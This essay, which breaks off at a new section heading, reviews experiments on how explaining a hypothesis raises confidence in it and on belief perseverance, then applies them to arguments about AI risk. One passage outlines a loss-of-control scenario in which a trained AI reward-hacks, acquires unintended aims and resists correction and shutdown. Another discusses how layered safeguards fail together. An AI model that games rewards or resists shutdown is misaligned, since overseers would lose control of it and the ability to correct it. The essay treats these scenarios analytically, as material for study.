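# How explaining a hypothesis raises confidence in it, and what this means for arguments about AI catastrophe and AI safety

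## The two effects and the question they raise about AI

People who explain why something might happen tend to judge it more likely afterwards. Hirt and Markman (1995), in *Multiple Explanation*, describe the first demonstration, an experiment from 1977. Participants read the case history of a psychiatric patient and wrote down why the patient might later have contributed to the Peace Corps, an American volunteer programme. Although they knew this event was hypothetical, they rated it as more likely than people who had not been asked to explain it did.

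The explanation effect is the rise in the judged probability of a hypothesis after someone explains why it might be true. Many papers, including Hirt and Markman's, call it "explanation bias", but the neutral name is better because the rise may not be a mistake. In *Explanation, Imagination, and Confidence in Judgment*, Koehler (1991) reviewed the experiments and found that imagining a possibility also raises confidence in it. Koehler proposed that people temporarily assume the hypothesis is true, consider how well it would fit what they know, and become more confident in it and less confident in the alternatives. Koehler calls the possibility under consideration the focal hypothesis.

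In the patient experiment, people worked out the explanation themselves, but people often read or hear explanations from someone else. In *The impact of explanations as communicative acts on belief in a claim*, Tešić and Hahn (2023) found that such explanations also raise confidence in a claim. Generating an explanation could still have a different effect. In *Explanation and Abductive Inference*, Lombrozo (2012) points out that a person who generates an explanation also goes through the process of explaining, while a person who receives one gets only the finished explanation.

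The second effect, belief perseverance, occurs when people keep a belief after the evidence that produced it has proved worthless. In *Perseverance in self-perception and social perception*, Ross, Lepper and Hubbard (1975) gave students false scores on an unfamiliar task, then told them the scores had been assigned at random. The students' impressions of their own ability still followed the false scores. So did the impressions of observers who had watched the whole procedure, including the experimenters' admission of the deception.

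*Perseverance of Social Theories* (Anderson, Lepper and Ross, 1980) gives an example that shows how the two effects connect. Fossils turn up in a region, and a scientist works out why early humans might have lived there. Perhaps it had fresh water and plenty of game. Then the fossils turn out to be worthless as evidence. The water and game still make it seem likely that people lived there, because the explanation doesn't depend on the fossils that prompted it.

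That is a hypothesis about how perseverance works, and Anderson and colleagues tested it. They found that people who had written an explanation held on to more of a discredited belief than people who had not. But the people who had written nothing held on to some of it too, so perseverance doesn't depend on an explicit request to explain. (They may have explained the evidence to themselves unprompted. The experiment can't rule that out.)

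### How the experiments work

The same 1980 study used the three methods this research relies on. Stanford students read about a successful firefighter and an unsuccessful one, along with each man's answers to a test of risk preference. The successful firefighter was the risk-taker for half of the students and the cautious one for the other half. The students wrote a page explaining the connection they had found, and most then learned that the experimenters had made it up. Finally, they all estimated how often good and bad firefighters in general would choose the risky answer.

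Random assignment means that chance decides which version a participant gets. Without it, the results would be nearly impossible to interpret. People who already think boldness makes a good firefighter would be the most inclined to explain why it does, and their high confidence afterwards would reflect only what they already believed. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average at the start, so a later difference between them must come either from what the experimenters did or from chance differences between the groups, which the statistical tests are meant to account for.

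A control group makes the same judgement without having explained anything, which provides a baseline. Anderson and colleagues' control group, who knew nothing about the two firefighters, expected good firefighters to give about 25 percentage points more risky answers than bad ones. Students who had explained why caution helps, and had then learned that the cases were fictitious, gave an average estimate of about minus 1. That looks like having no opinion, but it is about 26 points below the baseline. The students who had explained why boldness helps ended at 36, about 11 points above the baseline, so theirs was the smaller shift even though their estimate looks like a strong conviction.

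However, the comparison with the control group is weak because that group had only ten members, who took part in separate sessions and so were not randomly assigned. The comparison between the boldness and caution groups is more reliable because participants were randomly assigned to those two groups.

Debriefing means telling participants that information they received earlier was made up. It usually comes at the end of a psychology study, as a courtesy, but perseverance experiments put it before the judgements being measured. Anderson and colleagues told the students in writing that they had received their version at random, that other students had received the opposite one, and that the experimenters did not know the true relationship. They also urged the students to ignore the cases and answer from their own beliefs. The students seem to have believed the debriefing. When the experimenters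 talked to them afterwards, all of them could describe it accurately and none voiced any suspicion of it. They thought the relationship they had explained happened to be the true one.

### More confident and overconfident

An explanation experiment with a control group shows that people who explain a hypothesis are more confident in it than people who don't, but not that they are overconfident, meaning more confident than the evidence warrants.

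Suppose a control group gives an event a 10% chance and the people who explained it give it 20%. If the evidence supports 30%, explaining improved the estimate but left it too low. If the evidence supports 5%, both estimates were too high and explaining made the error larger. The ten-point gap is the same in both cases, so a researcher can't call anyone overconfident without also measuring what probability the evidence supports or how often events of that kind happen. For many of the questions people care about, no such measurement exists.

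Ordinarily, nobody can say exactly how far a belief should move when someone attacks it. Debriefing avoids this problem. Anderson and colleagues argue that when all the evidence that produced a belief turns out to be fictitious, most people would agree that the belief should return to where it started. Researchers can therefore judge whether a belief has moved far enough without knowing the truth about firefighters.

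Anderson and colleagues concede that even this standard has exceptions. A made-up case can make a reader notice a real causal process, or remember a genuine example they had been underrating. A belief that stays changed for either reason may be appropriate. But this defence can't justify the changes in both groups. One group came to see a more positive relationship than the baseline and the other a more negative one. The true relationship can't be both, so some students must have moved in the wrong direction, though the experiment doesn't identify which ones.

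### Three neighbours

Hindsight bias is the tendency of people who know how something turned out to think that it was always likely to turn out that way. The explanation effect needs no known outcome. (The founding experiments on hindsight, which Baruch Fischhoff published in 1975, have a mixed record. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists one successful repetition and two failures.)

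The conjunction fallacy is the mistake of judging a detailed event more probable than a less detailed event that includes it. This breaks a rule of probability whatever the facts are, unlike becoming more confident in a hypothesis after explaining it.

Ordinary persuasion by evidence is harder to distinguish from the effect of explanation, because explanations and evidence usually come together. A person persuaded by evidence becomes more confident because they learn a fact that would be less likely if the claim were false. An explanation need not contain any such fact. Tešić and Hahn use the example of the claim that cows give more milk when they listen to classical music. One explanation is that music relaxes cows and relaxed cows give more milk. Someone who hears only this explanation learns how the claim could be true, but would need evidence, such as milk yields from cows with and without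 the music, to learn whether it is true.

Lombrozo reports that both children and adults tend to mistake an explanation of why something is so for evidence that it is so, especially when evidence is unavailable. Philosophers make a related distinction between "how possibly" explanations, which describe how something could come about, and "how actually" explanations, which describe how it did. Only "how possibly" explanations are available for an event that has not happened yet.

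An explanation from another person also gives listeners information about that person. In Tešić and Hahn's experiments, giving an explanation made the explainer seem more reliable, and that impression accounted for part of the listeners' added confidence. Trusting someone who can explain a claim is often sensible, so some of this effect may be reasonable deference to a person who seems to know the subject.

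### Two accounts of AI

Arguments about the dangers of AI consist largely of "how possibly" explanations, on the alarming side and on the reassuring side.

A catastrophe mechanism is a step-by-step account of how AI could cause human extinction or permanently take control from humans. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), a review, collects several, and a common version is roughly this. Developers train a system by rewarding outputs that score well, such as those human raters like. The system learns to score well, which isn't quite the same as doing what its developers want, and it sometimes finds ways to get the reward without doing the task (reward hacking). During training it also acquires aims that went along with high scores but that nobody intended. Almost any aim is easier to achieve if the system is still running and has resources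 and influence, so a capable enough system resists correction and shutdown whatever its aims are, and in the end people can't regain control of it.

A safety mechanism is a step-by-step account of why an AI system will not cause serious harm. One widely used example is defence in depth, which means stacking up several safeguards so that each catches what the others miss. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes systems that combine a model trained to behave safely with filters on what goes in, filters on what comes out, and further monitoring of content. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, give the arithmetic that makes the idea attractive. A single safeguard that fails 1% of the time leaves a 1% chance of failure. Ten much worse safeguards, each failing 10% of the time, leave a chance of

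$$0.1^{10} = 0.0000000001,$$

or one in ten billion, provided that they fail independently and that harm requires all ten to fail at once.

The result depends almost entirely on that proviso. If the ten safeguards all fail in the same circumstances, the chance of failure is 10%, ten times that of the single good safeguard. Dung and Mai compared seven techniques for making AI systems safe and tentatively concluded that the techniques share many of their weaknesses. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that attackers still get past developers' safeguards at a high rate.

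The catastrophe mechanism has similar gaps. A reader can follow every step without learning how often training produces unintended aims, how far those aims would be from the intended ones, or whether a system that had them could successfully resist correction. Both accounts are easy to follow, but neither gives the quantities needed to decide how much to believe it. These gaps don't make either account false, and each has evidence for some of its steps.

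### The question

At least two things could convince somebody who spends an afternoon working through one of these accounts. One is the reasons it contains. The other is the act of explaining, which raised confidence in the Peace Corps contribution when there was no evidence for it. How much of the conviction comes from each?

Suppose a woman puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 5%. She then studies how one could happen, writes out an explanation, and raises her estimate to 20%. Suppose also that similar people who learn the same facts but don't explain how a catastrophe would happen move from 5% to 12%. Then about seven points of her fifteen-point rise come from the facts and about eight from the explaining. The same comparison would apply to an engineer who writes out why ten layers of safeguards will hold and whose estimate of the risk drops from 5% to 1%. If explaining moved both estimates,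 these two people could start with the same beliefs, learn the same facts and still end up far apart because one explained how a catastrophe would happen and the other explained why the safeguards would hold.

The two effects can't be separated as neatly as the sum suggests. Writing an explanation can bring to mind a good reason that the writer had known for years but never applied. The confidence this adds should be counted as an effect of the reasons, even though explaining produced it. In the firefighter study, the experimenters had invented the evidence, so they could retract all of it and measure how much belief remained. Researchers can't do the same with people who fear an AI catastrophe or trust a stack of safeguards, because the arguments for those views weren't made up for an experiment.

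## Experiments in which people explain an event they know is hypothetical

Lee Ross and Mark Lepper, who had given students false scores in 1975, suspected that explanations help a discredited belief persist. To test explanation by itself, they needed an event for which nobody had ever had any evidence. They ran the Peace Corps experiment and others like it with Fritz Strack and Julia Steinmetz, and published them as *Social Explanation and Social Expectation* (1977).

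Participants had to use a patient's case history to explain events such as contributing to the Peace Corps or, as Hirt and Markman mention, committing suicide.

The researchers also varied what people believed while writing. Some participants thought the event had really happened and learned only afterwards that it was hypothetical. Others knew from the start that it was hypothetical. In both groups, explaining the event raised people's estimates of its likelihood. The researchers ran the procedure with two patients and found the effect with each.

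The participants who knew from the start that the event was hypothetical provide the cleaner test. The others had first believed something false about the patient, and part of that belief may have lingered after the correction. Those who knew had only the case history, which was also available to people who explained nothing.

Hirt and Markman cite this result, as do Anderson and colleagues, but they report only that the event seemed more likely to people who had explained it, not how much more likely. That description would fit a rise from 5% to 7% or from 5% to 40%.

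### Is imagining enough?

Someone who explains an event usually pictures it too, and picturing it might be enough to raise confidence. Carroll (1978) tested this in *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, starting from the availability heuristic, the habit of judging how likely something is by how easily it comes to mind.

Before the 1976 US presidential election, Carroll asked 97 undergraduates to imagine either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning. Students who imagined a Carter victory gave Carter a better chance than those who imagined a Ford victory did. Carroll also asked some of the students to explain the result they had imagined. Their predictions were no different from those of students who had only imagined it.

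In a second experiment, 93 undergraduates imagined either a good or a bad season for the previous year's college football champions. Those who imagined a good season were more likely to predict an invitation to a major bowl game, a match for leading teams after the regular season. But they did not predict a better record of wins and losses, which is odd because a good season consists mostly of a good record.

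Carroll's finding that explaining added nothing is weaker than it sounds. If the 97 students were split evenly by candidate and by whether they also explained, each of the four groups had about 24 members. To see whether explaining adds anything, a researcher has to compare two gaps: the gap between Carter and Ford imaginers among those who explained, and the same gap among those who did not. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference between the gaps at the usual threshold of significance, the difference would have to be about

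$$2.8 \times \sqrt{\frac{4}{24}} \approx 1.1$$

standard deviations. (About two thirds of people's answers typically fall within one standard deviation of the average.) That is a very large effect by the standards of psychology. So explaining could have added a good deal to imagining without Carroll being able to see it.

There is also a problem with the comparison itself, because a student who pictures Carter winning may well picture how he wins, perhaps by carrying the South and a few big industrial states. The student has then formed a rough explanation without being asked for one.

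In *Use of the availability heuristic in probability estimates of future events*, Levi and Pryor (1987) compared people who imagined an outcome with people who imagined reasons for it, to try to separate the two effects. Later researchers usually cite the study as evidence that imagining reasons raises the probability estimate and imagining the outcome alone does not. This is compatible with Carroll's result if Carroll's students thought of reasons without being told to. That would also explain why asking them for an explanation changed so little, since many would already have had one.

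Other evidence also points to reasons. Flugstad and Windschitl (2003) had people read a doctor's estimate of how a hypothetical surgery would turn out. Everyone saw the same probability, but some read positive reasons for it and others read negative ones. The readers who saw positive reasons were more optimistic. An expert had already told them the number, so the reasons must have changed how good or bad that number seemed. (These readers received reasons and did not have to invent any, so the experiment bears on provided explanations more than on generated ones.)

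Imagining an event without reasons for it may still have some effect. In *The Prima Facie View of Perceptual Imagination* (2025), the philosopher Andrea Rivadulla-Duró draws on clinical and experimental work in which imagining something affected people's attitudes and behaviour much as perceiving it would. Rivadulla-Duró proposes that forming a mental image of something implicitly inclines a person to believe it. If that is right, a vivid image could raise confidence a little by itself, and reasons could raise it further. Carroll's experiments were too small to separate these two effects.

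### One's own future and past

The patient in the 1977 experiments was a stranger, and nothing participants wrote could affect what happened to him. When people make predictions about themselves, explaining an outcome might affect it. In *The Effects of Explaining Hypothetical Future Events* (1981), Steven Sherman, Skov and colleagues told people that they would be solving anagrams. People who first explained why they might succeed thought success more likely. Hirt and Markman also list this study among those in which explaining changed what people later did.

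This makes the higher estimates hard to criticise. If explaining success leads someone to try harder and solve more anagrams, the explanation has made success more likely, and a more confident prediction may be more accurate. A researcher who wants to show that explaining distorts people's judgement is therefore better off asking them about events they can't influence.

Imagining can change behaviour too. *Imagining Can Heighten or Lower the Perceived Likelihood of Contracting a Disease* (Sherman, Cialdini and colleagues, 1985) describes experiments from 1982 by Larry Gregory, Robert Cialdini and Kathleen Carpenter. People who imagined winning a contest, or being arrested for a crime, came to believe more strongly that it could happen to them. In another experiment, homeowners who imagined watching cable television and enjoying its benefits were more likely to subscribe when they later had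 the chance than homeowners who had not imagined it.

Sharman, Manning and Garry (2005), in *Explain this*, asked participants how confident they were that each event on a list had happened in their childhood. Two weeks later, participants explained how four of eight target events could have happened to them before the age of ten, and then rated the list again. They were then more confident about the events they had explained than about the ones they had not.

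The four unexplained events show roughly how much ratings change without an explanation. People's second answers often differ from their first even when nothing has happened in between. Somebody who first gives the lowest possible rating can only stay there or go up, so some ratings will rise whatever the researchers do. Any additional change in the ratings of the explained events can be attributed to explaining.

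The result is easy to overstate, because a person who moves from "definitely did not happen" to "probably did not happen" has become more confident in the event without believing or remembering that it happened. Some participants may also have recovered a real memory. Someone asked how they could have broken a window as a child might remember, while working out which window it was, that they did break one, and this would be a good reason to become more confident. The patient experiments don't have this problem, since participants had no memories of the patient to recover.

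### When the effect disappears or reverses

Researchers usually ask people to explain events that are fairly easy to explain. Sherman, Cialdini and colleagues asked what happens when people struggle or fail to imagine or explain one. They told students about a disease that was supposedly spreading on campus. One version had symptoms that were easy to picture, such as muscle aches and severe headaches, and the other had symptoms that were hard to picture, such as an inflamed liver. Imagining the easy version made students think they were more likely to catch the disease, and imagining the hard version made them think it was less likely.

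This suggests that people judge how likely an event is by how easily they can explain it. The average effect across published experiments may therefore depend on which events the researchers chose. A person who tries to explain a far-fetched event and gives up could end up thinking it less likely than before.

Ease alone can't explain the effect, though. In *Coming to Grips With the Past*, De Brigard, Szpunar and Schacter (2013) asked people to recall events from their own lives and think up other ways those events could have gone. The participants later imagined each alternative again, either once or four times. The alternatives they imagined four times became easier to picture and more detailed, but less plausible. Unlike the people in the childhood experiment, these participants knew what had really happened, and each return to an alternative may have reminded them of it. That is a guess,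 but it would fit with the effect being strongest when people have little other information.

*Belief Perseverance, Biased Assimilation, and Covariation Detection* (Craig Anderson and Katheryn Kellam, 1992) fits the same guess. Participants explained a hypothetical relationship and later saw new data about it. The new data changed their general beliefs, but their earlier explanations did not. Explanations seem to have had little influence once people had real information. We can't assume that an explanation's influence would fade in the same way on questions where no such information is available.

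Prior knowledge could strengthen or weaken the explanation effect. A football fan has more material for explaining why the weaker team might win, but also a firmer opinion about which team is weaker and more reasons to doubt the explanation. Edward Hirt and Steven Sherman studied this in *The Role of Prior Knowledge in Explaining Hypothetical Events* (1985), which Hirt and Markman count among the studies that found the explanation effect for sporting events. If an experiment averages fans together with people who never watch football, a modest average effect could mean that everyone's confidence changed a little or that one group's changed a lot.

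### Has anyone repeated the 1977 experiment?

No one seems to have directly replicated the original experiment, using the same materials and procedure, in the nearly fifty years since. Many experiments have tested the same idea with different materials. Koehler reviewed the early ones in 1991, and Hirt and Markman called the effect robust in 1995.

Agreement across elections, football and anagrams is some evidence for the effect, because a flaw in one set of materials would be unlikely to turn up in all of them. But the published evidence can look stronger than it is, because a researcher who tries new materials and finds no effect can easily blame the materials and leave the study unpublished. Many of these experiments also come from a period when small samples were normal and psychologists did not register their predictions in advance. In 2015 the Open Science Collaboration, a large group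 of psychologists, reported in *Estimating the Reproducibility of Psychological Science* that it had repeated 100 published studies and obtained a statistically significant result in only 36% of the repetitions. These are reasons to want a large modern repetition of the 1977 experiment, though they don't show that its result is wrong.

The closest recent attempt, *Considering Alternative Outcomes of Research* (Munnich, Adolfo and colleagues, 2023), did not go as its designers expected. They publicly registered their predictions before collecting data, then ran the same experiment first on 112 online workers and then on 166 psychology students. Participants read about four psychology studies, including one on whether early exposure to television delays language. They rated how surprising each study's result was and how likely a repetition was to give the same result.

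The researchers assigned participants at random to one of three groups:

| What participants learned | What they did first |
|---|---|
| No outcome | Explained why a particular outcome might occur, without knowing it was the real one |
| The real outcome | Explained it themselves |
| The real outcome | Read a ready-made explanation of it |

Munnich and colleagues predicted that people who read an explanation of the outcome would be the least surprised by it and the most confident that it would replicate. They found little sign of either. The groups' confidence in replication differed reliably in only one of eight comparisons (four studies, each tested on two sets of participants). That one was among students judging a study about changing answers on a test. Students who knew the outcome and explained it themselves were the most confident, averaging 3.19 on a scale from 1 to 5. Those who read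 an explanation averaged 2.78, and those who did not know the outcome averaged 2.64.

This result is weaker evidence against the explanation effect than it first appears, because the experiment had no control group that explained nothing. The comparison group, listed first in the table, had also written an explanation of the real outcome as something that might happen, which is almost exactly what the participants in 1977 did. If explaining a hypothetical outcome raises confidence in it, then it raised the comparison group's confidence too, and the difference between the groups would shrink or vanish.

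Everyone in the experiment also explained a different outcome just before giving their ratings. Munnich and colleagues suspect that this removed whatever bias there was, which is plausible, since several earlier researchers had used the same task for that purpose. The groups were also fairly small, with about 37 people each in the first experiment and 55 in the second, so the study could have missed a modest effect. It is decent evidence that a ready-made explanation does not have a large effect under these conditions. It provides very little evidence about whether generating an explanation has an effect compared with not explaining at all.

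The modern evidence is better for explanations that someone else provides, because Tešić and Hahn began their five experiments with a successful replication. The famous experiments, in which people write their own explanations, most need repeating.

### Were participants just being obliging?

A participant who spends ten minutes writing about why a patient might join the Peace Corps, and then rates how likely that is, may guess that the researcher hopes for a high rating. Psychologists call this experimenter demand. If participants raised their ratings to be helpful, the higher ratings would not show that they believed the event was more likely.

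As precautions in the firefighter study, Anderson and colleagues collected the answers anonymously and did not tell the experimenter in the room which version any student had received. The experimenter therefore couldn't hint at the expected answer, and the students had no particular person to please. But a student could still work out the hypothesis from the booklet. This problem is more likely in the childhood study, because each participant explained some events and not others, and could easily have noticed which ones interested the researchers.

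The pattern of results is more persuasive evidence against demand effects than the precautions are. Students who wanted to help would presumably have raised their estimates after imagining either version of the campus disease, but those who imagined the hard version lowered theirs. The students in Carroll's football experiment would have had no reason to go along with the experimenter on the bowl invitation but not on the season record. Hirt and Markman likewise argue that demand can't account for the results of their three experiments, in which some people explained a second outcome as well as the first. The homeowners who subscribed to cable television agreed to pay for it, which they probably wouldn't have done just to please a psychologist. They may have been giving in to a salesperson, but that would explain the result only if what they had imagined made them give in more often.

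A subtler version of the objection, which is harder to dismiss, is that participants may sincerely believe the event is more likely because the researcher asked about it. They may assume that a psychologist wouldn't pick suicide, out of everything a patient might do, unless something in the case history pointed to it. On this view, participants treat the question as a clue, and writing an explanation has no effect of its own. Telling them that the event is hypothetical doesn't remove the clue, because they can still assume the researcher had a reason for choosing it.

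Researchers can remove this clue by telling participants that the event was chosen at random and that other people got the opposite one. Anderson and colleagues did this when they debriefed the students in the firefighter study, and the students' beliefs still differed according to what they had explained. This is good evidence that the effect doesn't depend on the clue. But those students had also seen invented cases before they explained anything, so the study doesn't settle whether the same is true of people who begin with a purely hypothetical event. An experimenter could easily settle this by letting participants draw the event out of a hat.

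### How far the results reach

Researchers randomly assign what each participant explains, so these experiments can show that the task itself changes people's judgements, provided that participants aren't just giving the answers they think the researchers want. The experiments show an average effect, though, and most participants were American undergraduates judging something of little importance to them shortly after writing about it.

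The evidence on how long the effect lasts covers about a week. Hirt and Markman cite a 1983 experiment by Craig Anderson in which people remained more confident in a theory they had explained a week earlier. It doesn't show whether the effect would last several years, during which a person would meet new evidence and talk to people who disagree.

Researchers have studied experts less than students, though auditors are a partial exception. In experiments that used an unusual figure in a company's accounts, auditors changed their beliefs about a proposed innocent cause of the figure much as research on belief perseverance would predict. So professional training may not fully protect people from the effect. But an auditor looking at unfamiliar accounts is new to the question, unlike someone who has worked on one question for a decade.

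People who have already made up their minds about a hypothesis have probably explained it to themselves many times, so one more explanation might change their confidence very little. Any increase may have happened long ago. An experimenter who asked them to write out the explanation again might find no effect, even if explaining had done a great deal to form their view. To detect that earlier effect, researchers would have to recruit people before they had made up their minds, randomly assign each of them a side to explain, and follow them for years.

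## Experiments in which the evidence is withdrawn

The unfamiliar task for which Ross and colleagues gave out false scores in 1975 was telling authentic suicide notes from fake ones. They presented it to participants as a test of social sensitivity and empathy.

Hardly anyone knows how good they are at recognising real suicide notes, so the false score was nearly all that participants had to go on. Even after they learned that it was random, people who had "succeeded" rated their ability higher than people who had "failed", and expected to do better in future. (The participants in the two experiments were 60 high school students and 144 undergraduates, all of them female.)

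The observers, who had only watched, also kept their impressions, though they had no reason to be flattered or hurt by a stranger's score. This suggests that the impressions did not depend on pride or hurt feelings.

Ross and colleagues also tried a fuller debriefing. The standard "outcome" debriefing told people that their result was predetermined and random. The "process" debriefing also discussed perseverance, explaining how a false impression can persist after people learn that it is false. This generally removed participants' mistaken views of themselves, but the researchers don't claim that it corrected observers' views of them.

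The process debriefing may have helped people notice and correct a real error. But they had also just heard that people foolishly cling to discredited scores, so they knew which answer would look foolish and could have changed their answers without changing their beliefs.

### How much survived in the firefighter study

These experiments don't establish why the impressions survived, because the researchers didn't control whether participants explained their results to themselves. Anderson and colleagues controlled this in the second of their two firefighter experiments.

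In the first experiment, which had 70 students, everyone who read about the two firefighters wrote an explanation. A third of these students received no debriefing, so their answers show how strong the belief was beforehand. The students estimated how much more often good firefighters than bad ones would choose the risky answer. Without debriefing, those who had explained why boldness helps and those who had explained why caution helps were 66 percentage points apart. Among the debriefed students, the two groups were 37 points apart, so about 57% of the gap remained. The students also predicted how well four new trainees would do and estimated how firefighters would answer five new test questions. About 71% of the gap remained on each of these measures.

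Anderson and colleagues wrote that the theories had survived "virtually intact", which seems too strong for a loss of between 29% and 43%. They relied on the loss not being statistically significant, but with 10 or 20 students in each group, even a substantial loss could easily have failed to reach significance.

Some students in this experiment explained the relationship with a general reason, such as that a good firefighter braves danger to reach people in a burning building while a timid one stands by. Others only pointed out that the more successful man had chosen the riskier answers. The students who gave a general reason kept more of their belief after the debriefing. This fits the theory that explanations cause perseverance, since only a general reason still applies when the two men turn out to be fictitious. But the students chose which kind of explanation to write, and those who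 found the relationship most convincing may have been the most likely to think of a general reason for it. In the second experiment, giving a general reason was again associated with keeping more of the belief, but the association was not statistically significant.

The second experiment had 60 students in six groups of ten. A third of the students read the cases, wrote nothing and received no debriefing. Another third wrote an explanation and were then debriefed, and the rest were debriefed without writing anything. In each third, half had seen cases that favoured boldness and half cases that favoured caution. In the first experiment's debriefing, the researchers had retracted either the men's success and failure or their answers to the risk test, but this time they retracted both.

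The table gives the gap between the boldness and caution groups, calculated from the averages that Anderson and colleagues report. On the new test questions, for instance, students who received no debriefing averaged 42.1 in the boldness group and −38.5 in the caution group, a gap of 80.6 points. The percentages express each gap as a share of the one in the "No debriefing" column.

| What students judged | No debriefing, nothing written | Explanation, then debriefing | Debriefing, nothing written |
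|---|---|---|---|
| Answers to new test questions (percentage points) | 80.6 | 67.6 (84%) | 36.0 (45%) |
| Risky answers by good and bad firefighters in general (percentage points) | 111.4 | 74.3 (67%) | 53.5 (48%) |
| Success of four new trainees (scale from −4 to 4) | 5.2 | 3.8 (73%) | 0.8 (15%) |

On all three measures, more of the gap remained among students who had written an explanation. The difference was statistically significant for the three measures combined, but not for the measure about firefighters in general on its own. For the new trainees, the 15% of the gap that remained among students who wrote nothing was too small to distinguish from zero.

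Groups of ten give very imprecise estimates. For firefighters in general, explaining added 20.8 points to the surviving gap (74.3 minus 53.5). The 95% confidence interval, calculated from the test statistic that Anderson and colleagues report, runs from roughly −11 to 53 points, so explaining may have had no effect or may have doubled the surviving gap. The strength of the belief before any debriefing also differed between the two experiments. The gap was 66 points in the first and 111 in the second, even though only the students in the first had written explanations, which should have strengthened their belief.

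Another problem with the percentages for the students who explained is that the second experiment had no group that explained and received no debriefing, so the table compares these students with students who didn't explain. Explaining may have strengthened the belief before the debriefing. If so, the debriefing could have removed the same share of the belief from the explainers as from everyone else and still left the explainers with more. The extra belief would then be the ordinary explanation effect, with no added resistance to correction.

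Explaining also seems to have mattered mostly for students whose cases favoured caution. After the debriefing, their estimates for firefighters in general averaged −35.3 if they had explained and −14.0 if they had written nothing. Among students whose cases favoured boldness, the averages were 39.0 and 39.5. Judging by the control group in the first experiment, most people start out thinking that boldness helps firefighters. Perhaps they already have a reason for that belief and gain little by writing it down, but have to work out why caution would help. If so, explaining would raise confidence most for unfamiliar or surprising hypotheses. But there were only ten students in a group, so the pattern could be due to chance.

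Even if we take the averages at face value, explaining accounts for only part of the perseverance. On the new test questions, students who wrote nothing still showed a gap of 36.0 points, more than half the 67.6-point gap among those who explained.

Anderson and colleagues considered whether the students were only trying to stay consistent with an earlier answer. Before the debriefing, all the students who read the cases had to mark on a scale what relationship they saw in them. But Anderson and Ross had already run a study with the same materials and no such question, and found perseverance there too. The students' comments also suggest real conviction. One student, trying to be helpful, warned the researchers that "it will be impossible to convince anybody that the true relationship is negative", even though another group of students had just come to believe that it was negative.

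### One week later

Anderson and colleagues measured beliefs in the same session as the debriefing, when the explanation was still fresh. In Craig Anderson's 1983 experiment, published as *Abstract and Concrete Data in the Perseverance of Social Theories*, discredited beliefs lasted a week. That delay rules out the possibility that people were only repeating what they had written a few minutes before.

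Anderson also gave some participants case histories and others statistical summaries, which are better evidence because they cover more people. Beliefs based on the case histories survived the debriefing better. If perseverance depended on how good the evidence had seemed, the opposite should have happened. Anderson interprets the result to mean that a story about a person prompts readers to think about causes, while a table of numbers mostly doesn't. This is some evidence that people explain things unprompted, which would help account for why the students who wrote nothing still kept part of their belief.

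### Writing an explanation and reading one

Most people who hold a view about a complicated question read or heard the case for it rather than working it out themselves. Davies (1997), in *Belief Persistence after Evidential Discrediting*, tested whether an explanation people are given preserves a discredited belief as well as one they generate themselves.

In the first of three experiments, some participants wrote their own explanations for the outcome of an event, and others read explanations that Davies supplied. Before Davies discredited the outcome, the two groups believed in it about equally. Afterwards, the people who had written their own explanations kept significantly more of their belief.

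Perhaps the supplied explanations were just worse. Davies therefore repeated the experiment with better ones, which participants judged to be superior to the explanations people generated. The generated explanations still preserved more belief. A third experiment found the same difference for outcomes that were hypothetical from the start. There, Davies also asked for reasons why the outcome might not occur, and people who had written an explanation produced fewer of them than people who had read one. (Why contrary reasons become harder to find belongs with the theories of the explanation effect.)

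These results should reassure people who worry about being carried away by a well-written argument. If the argument is later discredited, a reader will probably be left with less unsupported belief than its author. It is especially surprising that better explanations did not leave more of this belief behind.

This is only partly reassuring, because Davies compared reading with writing, and reading may still have some effect, even if a smaller one. Outside the laboratory, people also do both. A person who reads an account of how AI could escape human control, retells it to a friend and answers the friend's objections has generated a good deal of explanation. So has an engineer who adapts a published safety argument to a new system. Writing and reading were also equally persuasive while the evidence stood, so readers get no protection until somebody discredits the evidence, which for most arguments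 never happens as cleanly as in a laboratory.

### When people know in advance that the evidence is false

In *The Transparency of Denial*, Wegner, Coulton and Wenzlaff (1985) told people before they received feedback on a task that it would be false. The feedback influenced their judgements anyway. If beliefs persist because people explain the evidence for them, this feedback should have had no effect, since people who know that evidence is worthless have nothing to explain. Wegner and colleagues therefore doubted that a belief needs an explanation to persist.

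This is a serious challenge to Anderson and colleagues' theory, at least as a complete account. The theory's defenders could reply that people explain even what they know to be false. Somebody who reads "you did badly" may think of a reason they would do badly before disregarding the score. But that reply makes the theory very hard to test, because any perseverance could then be attributed to an explanation that nobody observed.

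Clark and Lewandowsky (2026), in *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, in effect ran a modern version of the test. Participants watched what appeared to be secretly filmed footage of a local official, John Carter, admitting to taking a bribe. Carter was fictional, and the video was a deepfake that the researchers had made by putting one actor's face on another's body. Some participants first read a warning that this video was a deepfake. A control group watched a version in which slot-machine noise covered the confession. Everyone then rated Carter's guilt from −3 (definitely not guilty) to 3 (definitely guilty), with zero meaning that it was impossible to say.

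In the second of three experiments, the average rating was 2.14 among people who had no warning, 0.62 among people who had read the warning, and −0.29 in the control group. The confession therefore raised the rating by 2.43 points without a warning and by 0.91 points with one, so about 37% of its influence remained. Some participants may not have believed the warning, but the video also influenced people who did. In the first experiment, 52 of the 75 people who read the warning agreed that the video was fake, and their average rating was still 0.87, against −0.40 in the control group. More than half of those 52 relied on what Carter had said in the video when they explained why he was guilty.

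Clark and Lewandowsky point out that the way they framed the task may have affected the results. Participants judged a made-up man from a fake video inside a made-up story, and some may have assumed that the confession was part of the plot. Participants also had almost nothing else to judge him by. A warning that a video is fake isn't evidence that the man is innocent, and people who feel they ought to give an opinion may use whatever information they have. Later work has found that warnings make people trust such videos less. In *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings*, trust fell more when the supposed witness in the video seemed highly credible.

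If these results hold, explanation is very unlikely to be necessary for perseverance. The firefighter experiments and Davies's experiments suggest that explanation increases perseverance, and the results of Wegner and colleagues are compatible with that. A false score could have a lasting effect on everyone and a larger one on people who explain it.

### Corrections to news reports

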